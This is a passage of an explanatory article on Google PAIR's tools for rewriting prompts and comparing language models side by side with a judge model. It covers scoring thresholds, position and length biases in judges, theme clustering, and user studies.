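Google's own publicity contains a less obvious error. *Use AI to build AI* (Hawker, 2024) shows prompts before and after a Google tool rewrote them. One original asks for a weekly schedule and mentions two teams with a six-hour delay. The rewrite is longer and better organised, but it drops one of the teams and asks for a schedule for "a team with a 6-hour time difference". Neither paper behind the library measured how often such errors happen, so developers need to read each rewritten prompt and then test it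 against the old one.

### Later optimisers and Google's "refine prompt"

Newer optimisers tend to use more feedback at once. Google Cloud's *Few-shot prompt optimizer* takes a table of prompts and answers, together with either ideal answers or a list of criteria marked as met or unmet. It rewrites the system instructions, the standing text that a model receives with every request. Because it uses several answers, a single one should be less likely to skew the rewrite, but somebody has to prepare the table first. The data-driven method in Google Cloud's *prompt optimizer* is closer to the Labeler. It repeatedly tests prompts on labelled samples, but it isn't limited to sorting text into categories.

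GEPA, a research method from 2025, also has a language model diagnose failures in words and propose new prompts. It can use a system's intermediate steps, such as reasoning and tool use, while the Model Alignment library uses only the final answer. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform overview*, Google now offers a feature that analyses patterns of failure in agents and proposes changes to their instructions and tool descriptions.

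*SPRI* (2025) argues that fixed principles tend to be too generic, so its method has a model write new ones for every request instead. On one specialised task, these did as well as principles written by experts. However, a developer can't review them in advance, and being able to do so is one of the main attractions of PAIR's list.

The Model Alignment library has had no new version since 2024, but a version of its direct route continues in Google's cloud service. In November 2024, Google added "Refine prompt" to Vertex AI Studio, its workspace for trying out models. The user comments on an answer, Gemini drafts a new prompt, and the user accepts or rejects it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that Vertex AI Studio became Agent Studio on 22 April 2026. The feature is still available there, and Google Cloud's *Use AI-powered prompt writing tools* explains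 how to use it and lists ready-made comments such as "Make shorter" and "More casual". Users can also type a command to revise a prompt, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Studio capabilities*. Neither of these two pages mentions the Model Alignment library, so it's unclear how much of the original method the feature still uses.

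## Checking whether one model or prompt is better than another

A rewritten prompt can fix one bad answer but make others worse, so a developer needs to run the old and new prompts on many requests and compare the answers. A developer replacing one model with another needs to do the same check. LLM Comparator displays the results in a web browser, and its Python library can run the comparisons.

### How a judge model scores two answers

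Most requests to a language model have many acceptable answers, so a developer often can't mark an answer right or wrong. People can say which of two answers they prefer, but paying them to do this for thousands of prompts is expensive. In automatic side-by-side evaluation, another language model, called the judge model, compares the answers. Google's web.dev tutorial *Compare LLM capability with summarization* says the judge must be a larger, cloud-based model, which is likely to reason better.

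With PAIR's prompt, the judge compares how well two answers follow the user's instructions and answer the question. The judge writes an explanation and then picks one of seven verdicts. "A is much better" scores 1.5, "A is better" scores 1 and "A is slightly better" scores 0.5. The matching verdicts for B score -1.5, -1 and -0.5, and a tie scores 0.

PAIR collects several ratings for each pair of answers, usually six, and swaps the order of the answers in half of the runs, because judges can favour an answer for its position and may rate the same pair differently in another run. The pair's score is the average rating. A wins if the score is above 0.25, B wins if it is below −0.25, and anything in between is a tie.

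Suppose a developer compares two answers about the quiche, A from the repaired restaurant prompt and B from the old one. The judge might give these ratings (the numbers are invented):

| Run | Answer shown first | Verdict | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A is much better | 1.5 |
| 2 | A | A is better | 1.0 |
| 3 | A | A is slightly better | 0.5 |
| 4 | B | A is slightly better | 0.5 |
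| 5 | B | Tie | 0 |
| 6 | B | B is slightly better | −0.5 |

$$\text{score} = \frac{1.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 - 0.5}{6} = 0.5$$

A wins, but the average is 1.0 when A comes first and 0 when B does, so this judge seems to favor the first answer. Using both orders equally often cancels the effect, as long as the effect is about the same size in both.

The threshold stops one strong rating from deciding the result. One rating of 1.5 and five ties average exactly 0.25, which still counts as a tie. An earlier version of PAIR's paper used a threshold of 0.3, but this gives the same results because six ratings in half-point steps can't average between 0.25 and 0.3.

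Developers usually sum up an evaluation as a win rate. PAIR defines this as the share of scores beyond the threshold and says that 50% means no difference. That definition fits the 50% baseline only if ties count as half a win or are left out. With 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses, A's win rate is 40% if ties count for nothing, 55% if they count as half a win and 57% if they are left out. Win rates from different programs are therefore comparable only if the programs handle ties the same way.

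The data file for PAIR's tool has one prompt field per row, so a developer comparing two prompt templates would enter the diner's request there and label the templates as if they were two models. The standard judge would then receive the request but not the rules that the new template is supposed to enforce. A developer who cares about dietary restrictions should put them in a custom judge prompt, which PAIR's library accepts.

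### When, why and how the answers differ

LLM Comparator has a table with one row per prompt, showing both answers and the score. Words that appear in both answers are green. Clicking on a score opens the individual ratings with the judge's explanations. The charts next to the table also work as filters. PAIR organised them around three questions: when one model does better, why the judge prefers it, and how the answers differ.

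The "when" charts break the results down by category of prompt, such as coding or email writing. Each category has an average score and a win rate, with 95% confidence intervals. The tool highlights categories that differ significantly from a score of 0 or a win rate of 50%. Small differences take many prompts to detect. In one of PAIR's usage scenarios, a new model has a 54% win rate. Ignoring ties, the interval around that figure would exclude 50% only with about 600 prompts, and a single category will often have far fewer. Checking many categories also produces false alarms. If two models were equally good in ten independent categories, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one category showed a significant difference.

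To show why the judge preferred one model, LLM Comparator groups its reasons into themes. A language model first condenses the explanations for each prompt into short bullet points, using only the ratings on the winning side. In the quiche example, the summary would leave out the reason for preferring B in run 6. The tool then groups the bullets as follows:

1. A language model reads a sample of 200 bullets and proposes three to five labels, such as "is more concise".
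2. An embedding model turns every label and bullet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. PAIR has a language model paraphrase each bullet three times and averages the results, because otherwise "provides more creative text" and "provides more detailed text" could end up together just for their similar wording.
3. The tool compares each bullet with each label and assigns the bullet to every label that is similar enough. A bullet can have several labels or none.
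4. The tool drops labels that cover nearly the same bullets as another label.
5. The language model proposes three to five more labels for the bullets that still have none.
6. The process repeats until there are ten labels. The Python library stops at eight by default.

The measure of similarity in step 3 is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, u and v:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

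Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and PAIR gives 0.8 as an example threshold. Users can add or remove labels and see new groups within seconds.

For each label, the tool counts how often the judge preferred A and how often it preferred B. These counts are most informative when the split is very different from the overall result. If A wins 60% of all prompts, a 60 to 40 split in A's favour on one label doesn't show that A is especially strong there.

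The "how" panels analyze the answers themselves. One lists phrases of up to five words that are much more common in one model's answers than in the other's. Another lets users write their own tests, for example to count words or detect bulleted lists, and immediately shows the results for both models. PAIR first tried having a language model test for qualities such as tone while the user waited, but this was too slow and not accurate enough. Users can instead compute labels for such qualities beforehand and load them as extra columns.

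### The Gemma 1.1 example

PAIR's public demonstration compares the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 1.1 and 1.0 on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from different models. Gemma 1.1 has a win rate above 50% and leads in most categories, including humanities and maths. The judge's reasons are mostly about the amount of detail, but also include conciseness, engagement and structure. A test finds more bulleted lists in Gemma 1.1's answers. Many of Gemma 1.0's answers open with "Sure", but none of Gemma 1.1's do.

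This is a good demonstration of what the tool can find, but it doesn't show whether Gemma 1.1 was more useful. Its answers may have contained better information, or the judge may just have liked longer answers and lists. The charts would look much the same either way. Human ratings would help. In its paper, PAIR used 371 Chatbot Arena examples that came with people's votes on a different pair of models, but it replaced the votes with a judge model's ratings to illustrate the tool and didn't report how often the two agreed.

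### Evidence from Google's staff

In its first five months, more than 1,000 people at Google used LLM Comparator to analyse more than 2,500 evaluations. That is substantial use for an internal research tool, but only a little over 280 of them looked at three or more evaluations. Google's evaluation systems linked directly to the tool at the end of each run, so some of the others may have opened it just out of curiosity.

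PAIR also watched six employees analyse their own recent evaluations in sessions of about 45 minutes. One noticed that their model answered a coding prompt with code alone, while the baseline added an explanation. They filtered for coding prompts, found more cases, and saw that the baseline did better on the theme "Provide clear explanations". Another used to search by hand for phrases such as "I'm sorry" to find refusals. When they filtered for the theme "Avoids harmful content", the tool listed those phrases. A third looked into a category with an unusually high win rate, followed a theme about conciseness and found several irrelevant answers of only one or two words, which the win rate alone would not have shown.

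In a survey of 26 repeat users, 22 were satisfied with reading individual answers in the tool and 19 with the speed and ease of filtering and sorting. Only 12 were satisfied with its features for finding patterns. Of the 24 who answered questions about the tool's overall benefit, 20 said it helped them tell two models apart confidently and find ways to improve them.

All of these people worked at Google, and the survey went only to people who had used the tool several times, so it left out those who tried it once and gave up. PAIR also didn't compare LLM Comparator with the spreadsheets and notebooks that people had used before, or check whether users' conclusions about their models were right. The studies are good evidence that some professionals found the tool convenient, but they provide little evidence about whether it leads to better decisions.

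PAIR tested the grouping of reasons more formally on ten pairs of models, with at least 200 examples each. It compared its method with k-means, a standard method that puts each item in one group, and fuzzy c-means, which lets items belong to several. PAIR treated another language model's judgments of whether each reason implied each label as the correct groupings.

| Measure (higher is better) | LLM Comparator | Fuzzy c-means | k-means |
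| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the checking model | 0.630 | 0.430 | 0.189 |
| How distinct the labels are | 0.978 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Share of reasons covered by a label | 0.432 | 0.452 | 0.479 |

Agreement here is measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of assignments that both the method and the checking model made, divided by the number that either made. LLM Comparator did best by a wide margin. The comparison with k-means is rather unfair, though, because many reasons fit several labels or none, and k-means assigns each reason exactly one. The comparison with fuzzy c-means is more meaningful.

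PAIR gives the coverage figures too little attention. The differences between the three methods weren't significant, but all of them left more than half of the reasons without a suitable label. A developer who looks only at the ten themes could therefore miss most of what the judge wrote.

PAIR compared the checking model's judgments with people's on 800 pairs of reasons and labels and found 91% agreement. Most reasons don't fit most labels, so if PAIR picked the pairs at random, a model that rejected every pair might have agreed with people nearly as often.

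### When the judge is wrong

Even a perfect grouping would only organise the reasons the judge gave for its verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small judge models on pairs of summaries. Padding one summary with redundant text raised the probability of a verdict in its favour by 4 to 11 percentage points. The experiment was designed to see whether judges would present length as "detail", and between 30% and 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding. "More detailed" was also the most common kind of reason in the Gemma demonstration.

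Asking the judges to work through criteria such as accuracy and fluency before scoring made the problem worse. The problem nearly disappeared when the judges had to quote evidence for each criterion before scoring and couldn't change their notes afterwards. Tapwal and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, only on summaries, and gave no confidence intervals, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger judges.

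Length bias depends heavily on the judge and on what the extra words are. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred answers with an authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration in 100% of pairs with equal content. It also preferred formatted answers 100% of the time, but penalised obvious filler. The strongest of the study's 15 judges were close to neutral. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five judges favoured longer answers, one was roughly neutral and a Claude model slightly preferred shorter ones. It recommends testing the particular judge instead of assuming which length it favours.

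Newer judges are better in some ways. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured length effects about a tenth the size of those in studies from around 2023, although it used only one set of judging instructions. On a set of hard comparisons, agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, where 1 is perfect. Choosing a better judge may therefore improve an evaluation more than any chart. PAIR's library still has only one version, and its default judge is gemini-pro, an early Gemini model, so a newer model would be a better choice.

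Newer judge models are less affected by the order of the answers, but they still have other biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by the newer judges, beyond those that changed when the researchers repeated a prompt unchanged. For the older two, the figures were 37 and 21. But all five newer judges penalized good answers that contained padding, despite instructions to ignore length. Emotional wording and invented citations also swayed them about as much as they swayed the older judges. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, since a made-up citation is a fair reason to distrust an answer and an emotional rewrite can make it less clear.

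Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The typical 2026 language-model judge cost 37 times as much as these models. LLM Comparator could display the typed models' verdicts once a developer had converted them to scores, but its "why" panel would be empty because there would be no reasons to group. All eight typed models also had a position bias, so developers need to swap the order of the responses with these judges too.

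A developer can check a judge for position bias in LLM Comparator by opening the individual ratings and comparing the two orders, as in the quiche example. If the verdict flips with the order on many prompts, the judge can't tell those answers apart, and the average hides this. Swapping the order can also do harm, as *Judging the Judges* reports that it lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on deliberately deceptive examples.

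To check whether length affects the judge's scores, a developer can load the difference in word count as an extra column and look separately at pairs of similar length. If a model wins only when its answer is longer, the judge may be giving higher scores for length. The developer can write similar tests for bulleted lists, bold text and links. These checks show only correlation, since a longer answer may really be more helpful. A stronger test of formatting is to remove it from both answers and run the judge again. If the win rate falls towards 50%, the formatting probably caused much of the lead.

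The simplest check on the judge's reasons, and perhaps the best, is to hide the score column, read the answers and guess the scores before looking, as one of the six people PAIR observed did. A developer who does this with a few dozen prompts will soon notice if the judge's scores reflect different priorities from their own. Reading also helps with errors that the judge can't detect. In PAIR's scenario with the 54% win rate, the new model seems more up to date because it answers questions about the news where the old one apologises. The engineer worries that it is making things up and asks a colleague who specialises in that problem for help.

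A later method, described in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025), tests a judge's reasons directly. It condenses the judge's behaviour into a short set of rules and verifies them on individual cases, a step LLM Comparator lacks. People in the study found these rules more useful than those from a simpler method, but their understanding of the judge improved only marginally.

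### Close reading and outside use

Berry (2026), in *LLMbench*, criticises LLM Comparator from the perspective of the digital humanities, which use computers to study texts. He calls it useful engineering but says it serves model developers, especially those making products. Its charts and summaries move away from the details of individual answers because it analyses the model rather than the text. His own program, LLMbench, puts two answers side by side for annotation and shows how probable each word was and which other words the model could have chosen.

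The criticism fairly describes LLM Comparator's purpose but understates how useful the table is. In PAIR's survey, 18 of 26 users said they often spent time reading individual prompts and answers. However, the tool doesn't let users annotate an answer or see how it might have been different.

That second limitation matters to developers too. Berry sent one prompt to Gemini 2.0 Flash five times, and on average two answers shared only 42.4% of their words. LLM Comparator repeats the judge's rating six times, but its data format holds only one answer from each model per row, so a clear win on one prompt may be due to chance. Using many prompts reduces this effect on the overall win rate, but a developer who cares about a particular request should generate several answers to it and enter each pair as a separate row.

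Other researchers have mostly cited LLM Comparator as background. In *Token Signatures of Code*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) list it among tools for comparing language models and say that none of them focuses on code. Their own system learns to tell two models' programs apart by how often certain words occur. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of tools for education, mentions LLM Comparator and argues that course designers lack the kind of displays that model developers have. Neither study used LLM Comparator to evaluate a model.

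There are some signs of interest outside Google. By August 2025, 467 people had bookmarked the code on GitHub and 42 had made their own copies, according to deps.dev's *PAIR-code/llm-comparator*. PAIR's Python library for the tool had 127 downloads in one month that spring. The download count leaves out people who use the web page without the library, but it suggests that few outside developers were running PAIR's whole procedure even before the code became a read-only archive.
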